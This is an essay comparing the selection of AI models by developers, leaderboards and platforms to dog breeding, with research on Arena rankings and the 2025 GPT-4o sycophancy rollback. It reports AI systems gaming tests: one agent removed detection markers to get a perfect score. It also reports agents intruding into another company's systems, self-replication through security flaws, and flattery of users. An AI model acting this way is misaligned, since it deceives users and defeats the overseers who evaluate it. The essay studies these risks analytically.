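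A model can spread because it is useful, because it only appears useful, or because a company depends on it too heavily to switch it off. Hendrycks also expected models to be sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. People trying to reward correct answers can only reward those they believe are correct, so training may favour answers that confirm their mistakes.

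The step from selection to selfishness is the weak part of the argument. Lewontin's conditions apply to Pugs as well as wolves, and they do not determine which traits will spread.

### AI as a domesticated animal

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They agree that Lewontin's broad definition covers AI, but it also covers breeding, where people choose which animals reproduce. They argue that the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody makes that choice.

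Boudry and Friederich use a scale that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 to separate textbook cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. A population is closer to the textbook case if it copies traits accurately, if small changes in traits produce small changes in success, and if success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Growing empires are a marginal case, because some expand more than others but they don't clearly reproduce. Boudry and Friederich place AI towards the marginal end because developers borrow ideas from rivals, redesign systems in large leaps, and choose what to keep with some foresight.

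Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, pedigree dogs are domesticated, but house cats are only partly so because most choose their own mates. AI models are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. Breeders usually refuse to breed from dogs that attack people, and AI developers likewise have reason to remove signs of deceit or power-seeking from their models.

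Boudry and Friederich accept that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders have selected dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision could become dangerous. Their reply rebuts the claim that competition by itself makes machines selfish. It is less complete against the possibility that a system could understand how people select AI systems and hide its aims from them. They answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, which leaves its selfishness unexplained, but they accept that deception could arise without gradual evolution.

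### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control. One of its examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, an experiment in which small computer programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some programs evolved to be parasites, and others evolved to parasitize them.

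Müller and colleagues think some AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to rewrite one of them, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests. He is right that people set the criteria, but their control over selection didn't prevent a result they didn't want. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe how one of the machine's agents got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the researchers relied on to detect the problem.

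In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that farmers and breeders select traits such as fur colour, which don't affect their control over the animal, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which does affect control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control, but this is weak reassurance about systems that can do more than play chess. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an OpenAI evaluation from that year in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The intrusion shows that people can control which systems get copied without fully controlling what those systems do, although evolution did not cause it.

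Müller and colleagues also object that developers are not the only selectors. Even if a company chooses docile models, downstream platforms may select for "engagement, virality, or evasion of filters". Boudry replies that people are still choosing. He compares the result to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. The pursuit of profit, not blind evolution, caused the harm to smokers. Boudry adds that breeding normally involves many independent selectors, and that their different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same bad trait.

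PNAS published a short version of Boudry's argument in July 2026, along with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a very complex system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have nearly always worked this way, choosing dogs by their visible traits without knowing the underlying genetics. His response is less reassuring than he intends, because breeders who chose by appearance missed loose hips and recessive diseases.

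Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions and copied themselves by exploiting security flaws. Such abilities could lead to an ecosystem scenario, but evolution also requires inherited differences that affect which copies spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable criteria for when a system has become capable of evolving. Breeding is the better comparison for today's AI products, since companies still decide which models to train, sell and withdraw.

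### Whose interests the selection serves

Even if animal breeding is a good model for AI, the comparison isn't reassuring. Pugs are thoroughly domesticated, yet many cannot breathe properly. Breeders control the selection, but that doesn't determine whose interests it serves.

Boudry's cigarette example leads to the same conclusion. It is a good argument against calling addictive products selfish replicators, but being designed by people doesn't make cigarettes any less harmful. The example also leaves out harm that nobody wants. Tobacco companies gained from addiction, but show judges gained nothing from the blocked airways that came with the short faces they rewarded. A platform that rewarded long conversations could similarly encourage flattery even if nobody there wanted users to be misled.

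Having many selectors does not guarantee variety. Thousands of Bulldog breeders made their own decisions, but they followed one breed standard and competed before judges who applied it. Many AI developers could likewise move in the same direction if they all competed on the same leaderboard.

Boudry and Friederich treat consumer preferences as the main selective pressure in a market. Their most favourable example is aviation, where airlines compete on safety and an accident can ruin a company's reputation. They note that security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They also credit regulation and better engineering for airline safety.

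Aviation meets conditions that many other markets don't. Plane crashes are public, and passengers badly want to avoid them and can choose another airline for their next flight. Dog owners often mistake noisy breathing for a normal trait and keep the same dog for ten years. A procurement officer may choose the AI system that a whole workforce has to use, and a platform may decide which models its customers can try. A user who gets a flattering but wrong answer may never discover the mistake. The premise about consumer preference therefore needs testing.

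Boudry and Friederich asked whether AI would become selfish and power-hungry, so this does not refute them. A system can serve its users badly without wanting anything. Boudry describes today's models as so obedient and helpful that they can be "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". He and Hendrycks disagree about natural selection, but both describe conditions in which flattery would spread.

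### Variation, inheritance and selection in AI

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text. The model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output. At each step of training, a computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The gradient shows how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. Training uses it to move the parameters repeatedly in the direction that should reduce the error. A breeder who wants shorter muzzles has to wait for a dog with a shorter muzzle to be born and then breed from it. Gradient training calculates which changes to make to a single model, so it doesn't need a population of variants to select from.

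*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats gradient training as part of a model's development, comparable to a puppy growing up. On this account, selection takes place among whole trained models:

- **Variation** comes from differences in design, training data and later adjustments.
- **Inheritance** occurs when a developer starts from an older model's parameters or trains a new model to imitate an older one's answers, a method called distillation.
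- **Selection** occurs when developers keep some models and build on them, guided by test scores, performance in use and users' preferences.

An experiment in the same paper shows how selection among models can change what training teaches. The researchers trained small models to predict text written in Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets. Each model inherited a setting between 0 and 1 that controlled how much code with brackets its training included. The researchers then favoured models that better distinguished correctly bracketed code from scrambled code, although the training data never labelled code as correct or scrambled. Over 25 generations, the average setting rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

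The paper acknowledges that its assumptions fit small, controlled populations better than the commercial AI market, where tests and users' demands keep changing. Training and selection also overlap in practice. When a developer uses people's ratings as the target for gradient training, the raters influence the model much as judges influence a breed, but whole models don't compete with each other.

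### Similarities and differences

| | Pedigree dogs | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mostly chance differences between puppies | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| What passes to the next generation | Genes from two parents | Parameters, data, designs or imitated answers |
| Who influences selection | Judges, breeders and buyers | Developers, leaderboards, platforms, procurement officers and users |
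| What selectors mostly see | Outward shape and movement | Answers and test results |
| Changing a trait directly | Impossible with ordinary breeding | Often possible through further training |
| Borrowing from other lines | Closed stud books prevent it | Common, even between rival companies |
| Undoing a mistake | Takes generations | Can be as quick as restoring an earlier version |
| Who lives with the result | The dog and its owner | The user |

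Dog breeding and AI development are alike mostly in how people judge the candidates. They differ mostly in how quickly and directly people can change them, which gives AI developers a large advantage. A Pug breeder who regrets the flat face has hardly any longer-faced Pugs to breed from, while a developer who regrets a model that flatters users can retrain it or bring back the previous one.

Speed helps only if the target is right, as Lo and Zhao show with a mathematical model. In it, a population chooses between two actions, and it grows fastest if a certain share of its members, p, choose the first. If the actual share is f, the growth it loses is:

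loss = p × ln(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the loss is zero when f equals p. Suppose the population starts at 0.4 and the best share is 0.6, but the evaluator wrongly aims for 0.7.

| Share choosing the first action | Loss according to the evaluator | Real loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.184 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.023 |

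At first, the evaluator's measure and the real result both improve. Between 0.6 and 0.7, the evaluator's measure keeps improving while the real result gets worse. Breeders who rewarded ever shorter muzzles could have gone past a healthy length in the same way.

Lo and Zhao prove that when the target is wrong, testing more variants in each generation only brings the population to it sooner. In their simulations with a correct target, removing 99 per cent of the loss took an average of 6.2 generations with one new variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. When the target is wrong, the population approaches it at the same long-run rate. The population as a whole can still recover if some members already behave correctly and real results determine which members multiply, but recovery is slow when the evaluator's error is small. In an AI market, recovery would require users to notice the real results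 and have a better system available.

Quick reversal also depends on someone wanting it. Dalmatians with healthy urine already existed, but the American Kennel Club kept them out of its registry for decades after breeders objected. A company could be just as slow to withdraw a model that users like, even though restoring the old one would be technically easy.

Borrowing between companies has mixed effects too. AI has no closed stud book, so a developer can adopt a rival's solution to a problem, much as the pointer supplied the gene that Dalmatians lacked. But if many developers build on the same model, its hidden faults can spread as a popular sire's do. Lo and Zhao give a related warning in their paper on coevolution that AI systems with the same parameters and infrastructure may all fail together.

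### Engineering and responsibility

In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson objects to applying biological metaphors to systems that people engineer, because the power to engineer them "gives us a different kind of responsibility" from the one people have towards true evolution. Her objection is strong against describing AI as evolving with nobody in charge, but weaker against comparing AI development to breeding, since breeders are responsible for the matings they arrange.

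Bryson's point still limits how far AI companies can use that comparison as an excuse. Victorian breeders did not know how inheritance worked, and no breeder could rewrite a puppy's genes after noticing a problem. Developers also understand their systems imperfectly, but they choose the training data, set the targets and can change a model after its release. If they know that a model misleads people and don't fix it, they have less excuse than Victorian breeders had.

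The comparison between dog owners and AI users does not depend on AI systems having interests of their own. Much of what is wrong with breeding Pugs to have flat faces is that the dogs suffer, but the argument about AI relies only on the fact that owners live with choices somebody else made. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That may be true within a single conversation, but if users prefer flattering answers and the developer builds its next model on the one they liked best, flattery can spread even though the model gains nothing from it.

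## Leaderboards as selectors of AI models

A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by test scores or by people's votes. The best-known voting leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called LMArena until January 2026. Companies compete for the top places much as breeders compete at dog shows, but on Arena anyone with a web browser can judge.

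### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a question or request, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor then votes for one answer or for a tie. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that visitors picked a winner nearly three quarters of the time.

Simply counting wins would flatter a model that had faced weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, π. The probability that model i beats model j is:

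P(i beats j) = πi ÷ (πi + πj)

Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. A should beat B in 60 per cent of votes (3 ÷ 5), and B should beat C in 67 per cent (2 ÷ 3). Nobody knows the real strengths, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the votes. It can then predict that A would beat C in 75 per cent of votes (3 ÷ 4), even if voters have never compared the two.

Arena converts the strengths into points on a scale borrowed from chess. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51 per cent. Models several places apart can therefore be almost equally popular. Arena now shows, next to each model's rank, the range of places where its true rank might fall.

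### Who uses the rankings and who pays

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Developers also use the votes before a launch. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site under the codename "summit".

Arena voters come closest to deciding which model survives when developers test models there before launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a development team usually has several candidates, each better at different tasks. A clear lead on Arena can settle which one the team releases.

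Arena is free for visitors and earns its money by selling developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models performed with its voters. The service started in September 2025 and was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. In October 2026 investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Kennel clubs take money from the people whose dogs they judge, as Arena does from the developers whose models it ranks. This doesn't prove favouritism in either case, and Arena's analyses would be worth little if customers stopped trusting its rankings. But most people who will use the top-ranked models are not Arena's customers, and many have never voted on Arena.

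### Picking the best of 27

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. The team began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

They found that some developers tested many private variants at once and published only the score of the one they released. Meta was testing 27 in March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. The public never saw most of those scores, just as it never sees the hip X-rays that dog owners decide not to submit.

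Picking the highest of several scores makes a model look better than it is, even if the variants are identical. Suppose ten copies of one model each have a true score of 1,200, and chance variation in the votes gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the ten will score about 1,215 on average, and the best of 27 will score about 1,220.

Cohere submitted two copies of the same model to Arena's leaderboard. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four rival models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who can choose to publish the higher score still gains four places. Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

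How much private testing helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues' paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. Eleven points could raise a model a few places where scores are close, but would not put a poor model at the top.

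New votes correct for luck but don't remove real differences in how much voters like each variant, so a developer that tests 27 variants and picks the most popular one will keep that advantage. Arena's operators wrote in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". They are right if people vote for the answers that serve them best. If voters also reward something else, such as charm, more testing will produce more of that too.

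### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 one of Meta's new models, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the version voters had liked was "optimized for conversationality". Meta had released a different version for download.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

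The comparison with dogs is imperfect here. A champion Pug passes its flat face to its puppies, whereas people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one voters had preferred. They may have chosen Maverick because of its misleading rank, but they didn't have to live with the traits that earned it.

After the criticism, Arena said it would state openly that any developer could test several variants, and would label the models it had retired. If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, the winning variant's score would be "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes. Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, to publish every variant's score, and kept its policy of publishing results only for models the public can use.

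### Training on the voters' questions

Developers whose models appear on Arena also receive the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of this data and Google 19.2 per cent. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9 per cent.

Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent. That is close to 38.6 per cent, the sum of the researchers' own two figures, so the main dispute is about fairness. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. As a result, developers already at the top learn the most about what voters ask.

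Old questions are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came up again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training. Each version competed against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 hard questions from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

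| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena pointed out that an AI judge and 500 fixed questions are not the same as live votes from people. The experiment therefore can't show how many leaderboard places a developer would gain. But it suggests that a model can do twice as well on Arena's questions without gaining any academic knowledge.

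For users, this is less worrying than the dairy cow's loss of fertility, because the model with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points on the exam. Part of its gain may also be real, since people want good answers to the kinds of questions they ask on Arena. But a multiple-choice exam would not measure whether the model had become more flattering.

### What catches a voter's eye

Voters respond to how an answer looks. In 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced "style control", which adjusts the rankings for the length of an answer and for its headings, bold text and lists. The adjustment adds a term to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

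log odds that A beats B = A's score − B's score + c × (difference in style)

The computer estimates c from the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, c accounts for that advantage and removes it from the models' scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two similar corrections in May 2026, for votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters had favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

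Dog shows have no equivalent adjustment. A kennel club could in principle work out how far judges favour short muzzles and adjust the placings, but it would have to admit that the preference was a mistake. The method can only correct a bias that somebody has thought of and measured. Counting headings is easy for a computer, but measuring how far an answer flatters the person who asked is much harder.

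Appearance matters most on leaderboards for image-generating models. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces in groups of four. They told participants that AI had generated all the faces, although half were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by personal taste. Both groups tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when comparing two real photographs. The bias was weaker among those who judged quality, so the instructions made a difference. The wording of a breed standard might similarly affect how judges rank dogs.

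The researchers then used these choices to simulate a leaderboard. Attractive AI faces beat less attractive real ones by about 124 points, which corresponds to winning two votes in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

The bias also affects how developers train image generators. Many use a scoring model, trained on people's choices to predict which picture they will prefer. Mannering and colleagues altered 40 features of faces one at a time and tested how five such models scored the results. In four, attractiveness was more closely linked to the score than any other feature. Generators tuned to get high scores from these models made faces younger and more feminine, and could produce an attractive face even when the user asked for an unattractive one.

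This is the closest parallel in AI to a show judge. People reward a pleasing appearance when they are supposed to be judging something else, and the product gets worse at doing what its user wants. The harm is far milder than a dog's blocked airway. The study was also small, its leaderboard was simulated, and real image leaderboards include many pictures without faces.

### How far a ranking can be pushed

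Dishonest voters could do more damage than honest voters who are swayed by how an answer looks. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 past votes covering 55 models. Single methods lifted some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination of methods lifted one by 45. Gains of two or three places took less than 2 per cent of the votes.

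They did not try this on the live site, where it would be harder. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, and the effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. But some of its specialised leaderboards have no more votes than the test data.

Rankings can also shift when nobody cheats. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or leaving out one company's family of models could move an unrelated model by up to four places, so a model may rise from sixth to third without having improved.

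### Tests with fixed answers

Many leaderboards use fixed sets of problems instead of votes. A computer checks the answers, so a charming style doesn't help, but fixed tests have other weaknesses. SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real faults in open-source software, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A developer choosing between two variants by their scores might therefore have kept the one that had memorised more solutions.

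In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, instead grades a model's code on whether the person who maintains the project would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent in November 2026, the best result in a comparison by its developer, Anthropic. Maintainers have to live with the code they accept, so their standard is more like a dairy farmer's than a show judge's. The grade is only an estimate of the maintainer's decision, and maintainers can accept code that causes trouble a year later.

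Arena has moved in a similar direction. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models partly by how they do on people's real tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to try again. One measure at first gave models credit for fixing mistakes after users corrected them, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and a model could earn none if it got everything right. Arena changed the measure on 30 September, less than four months after the launch, whereas American breed clubs must wait five years between revisions of a standard.

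In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which covers failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished work. Users can easily miss these failures, as puppy buyers miss bad hips, so a ranking that includes them could give people information they would struggle to find themselves.

A flawed test can still rank models usefully, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). His main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which developers competed for years. When researchers built a new test in the same way, image-recognition models scored lower than on the original but ranked in nearly the same order.

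This is good evidence against the view that Goodhart's law makes every popular benchmark worthless. But it doesn't show that a benchmark measures what users need, just as agreement between two panels of judges on the best Pug in the ring doesn't show that the dog can breathe easily.

### Rankings for people who disagree

A single ranking also hides disagreement between users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. Sixty per cent of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse. The Bradley-Terry method follows the majority and puts f last. If users try only the top three models, the minority will try the three they like least.

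Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this. A list of the top k models should not leave out any model that more than 1/k of users prefer to everything on the list. In the example k is 3, and 40 per cent is more than a third, so the list would have to include f. Their method comes close to satisfying the rule, and it did better than Bradley-Terry in experiments based on Arena's data. But it requires each participant to compare many pairs of models, and a casual visitor may vote only once.

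Jung and colleagues' tool lets users choose the topics that matter to them and see how the ranking of models changes. About 30 per cent of the prompts they studied concerned programming and AI, and 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Models' rankings varied by topic. Ten practitioners who tried the tool found it useful for choosing a model, but the study was too small to show that they chose better models.

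Both proposals would help someone whose needs differ from the majority's, but they would not help with a mistake that nearly all voters make. If people in every group prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, giving each group its own favourite will still give them all flattering answers.

Another problem is that developers can gain by training a model specially for a test. Fleisig and colleagues describe a remedy for this problem, which Hardt and two colleagues analysed in 2026. The organisers would give every model the same kind of practice before comparing them, so developers would have less to gain from training for the test in private.

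### Whether leaderboards meet the conditions for harm

Leaderboards rank candidates against each other, which gives developers a reason to keep outdoing their rivals. They also rely on a proxy, since an Arena voter sees two answers and usually has no independent way to check them. But some proxies are better than others, and Arena has corrected several faults in its own. A show judge's preference for a short muzzle conflicts with the dog's need to breathe, whereas a clear and helpful answer is often also correct.

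The comparison with dog shows is weaker on who lives with the results. Voters are users of a kind, since they ask their own questions and read the answers, while a show judge doesn't have to live with the dog. Since March 2026 Arena has also turned a tenth of its ordinary chats into contests, which brings in longer and harder questions from people in the middle of a task. But voters lose nothing by voting carelessly. More than 1,000 of the prompts that Jung and colleagues studied were simple greetings, and voters chose a winner in 79 per cent of those contests, although the answers often hardly differed.

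Whether users can notice the harm and leave depends on what they use a model for. A programmer will soon notice that code fails and can switch models the same day. Someone who asks about a medical symptom may never learn that the answer was wrong. Even so, giving up a model is far easier than giving up a dog, unless an employer or a platform chose the model.

So the conditions are only partly present, and there is little direct evidence of harm. Nobody seems to have run an AI version of the University of Minnesota's cow experiment, developing one line of models to win votes and another without regard to votes, then comparing how well each served its users. The best-known case of a model learning to flatter from people's ratings, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, involved feedback from the company's own users, not a public leaderboard.

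## Platforms as selectors of AI behaviour

Most people reach an AI model through a platform, such as a phone, a messaging app or a chatbot's own website. The company that runs the platform decides which model answers them. If it also develops the model, it decides which version of the model's behaviour to keep, often by trying new versions on some of its users. Users have more influence than dog owners, who have no say in a mating, because the company watches how users react, though it chooses which reactions to count.

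### The model that comes with the phone

In June 2026 Apple announced a new version of Siri, the assistant on its phones. Charlton (2026) reports in *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* that Apple and Google developed the models together from the technology behind Google's Gemini. The models run on the phone or on Apple's servers. Apple wanted to distinguish Siri from Google's products. Luis A. (2026) reports in *Apple quiere dejarlo claro* that Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, said Siri doesn't use the models Google offers its customers or get answers from Google Search.

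People who buy an iPhone can install another chatbot, but Siri has an advantage. It opens from a side button, can read the screen and can act inside other apps, so a rival has to be good enough for people to bother opening it. Office software with a built-in assistant probably has a similar advantage. This may suit users, since Apple can test models far more thoroughly than a phone buyer can, and bad answers from Siri would hurt Apple's reputation.

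Siri also chooses between resources for each request, using a component that Apple calls the System Orchestrator. *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) counts five models behind Siri and notes that Apple doesn't offer the new version in the European Union. Automatic routing saves people from picking a model for every question. But someone who gets a poor answer may not know which model produced it, and so can't learn to avoid it. A company that pays for the computing also has a reason to send requests to a cheaper model, though Apple isn't known to do this.

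A model's place in a company's menus can affect whether the company keeps it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT because few people still used it. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima puts the figure at 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users a day. By then only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat, so OpenAI itself caused some of the decline.

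### Keeping rivals out of WhatsApp

Meta went further and kept other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. In 2025 EU regulators began examining new terms for the app's business customers, fearing that the terms would leave users with only Meta's chatbot. Meta then offered to let rivals in for a fee, but the European Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was too high for them to sustain. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). The order can last until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta had five working days to comply with the order, the Commission's first interim order of this kind since 2019 (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026).

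Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other huge companies would get a free service that many European businesses pay for. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta had also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified keeping them out, but the Commission rejected both arguments. Meta's complaint about the price has some force. Its claim that rivals don't need WhatsApp is harder to accept, because people tend to use the assistant in the app they already have open.

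Meta's original terms worked rather like a closed stud book, since the company that ran the platform also decided which assistants could join it. The Commission's order gives WhatsApp users more assistants to choose from but does nothing to make them more honest.

### Choosing by what users do

A company can compare two versions of a chatbot by running an A/B test, in which it gives each version to a random group of users and measures what they do. In a hypothetical test, 60 per cent of the 100,000 people given version A return within a week, compared with 61 per cent of the 100,000 given version B. If the two versions were equally appealing, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 200,000 tests. No single user would notice the difference, but the company can detect it, keep version B and repeat the process with the next update.

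The test doesn't tell the company why people came back. They may have got better answers, or they may have enjoyed being praised.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. During part of its training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. OpenAI also decides how much each signal counts, much as the selector in the earlier invented breed set the weights for looks and health.

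The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of past chats. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a test for it. The company put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts and released the new version, a decision it later admitted was "the wrong call".

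OpenAI's written specification for the model already stated that the assistant's purpose was to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as quoted by Fortune. This rule had as little effect as the clause on open nostrils in the French bulldog standard, because the measurements used to decide the release rewarded something else.

The new version also encouraged people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users on X and Reddit began baiting it. When one asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

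In its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account it made more specific commitments:

- It would test new versions for sycophancy before release.
- Concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even if A/B tests looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
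- Some updates would have an early trial with volunteers.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Letting concerns about behaviour block a release matters most, because users' approval then no longer settles the question.

The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but the Journal reported that the restored version, from March, was still sycophantic. Willison noted at the time that a March update of GPT-4o had just reached second place on Arena. If that was the version OpenAI restored, Arena voters had also liked it.

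It is less clear whether leaderboards helped cause the problem. OpenAI doesn't mention them in either of its accounts. The Journal's sources traced GPT-4o's appeal to its training on OpenAI users' choices between millions of pairs of slightly different answers. But the Journal also reported on a later memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of Arena. So OpenAI cared about its rank, but that doesn't show that the ranking led to the April update. Futurism took the memo to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy in return for more engagement, but the words it quotes don't establish this, since better use of feedback could also mean discounting praise for flattering answers.

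### Models that compete for an audience

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its update can't isolate the effect of users' approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried to test this effect directly with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

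For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another AI model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In one version of the method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another AI model checked the messages for false claims and other problems. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after the version of training that included comments.

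| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
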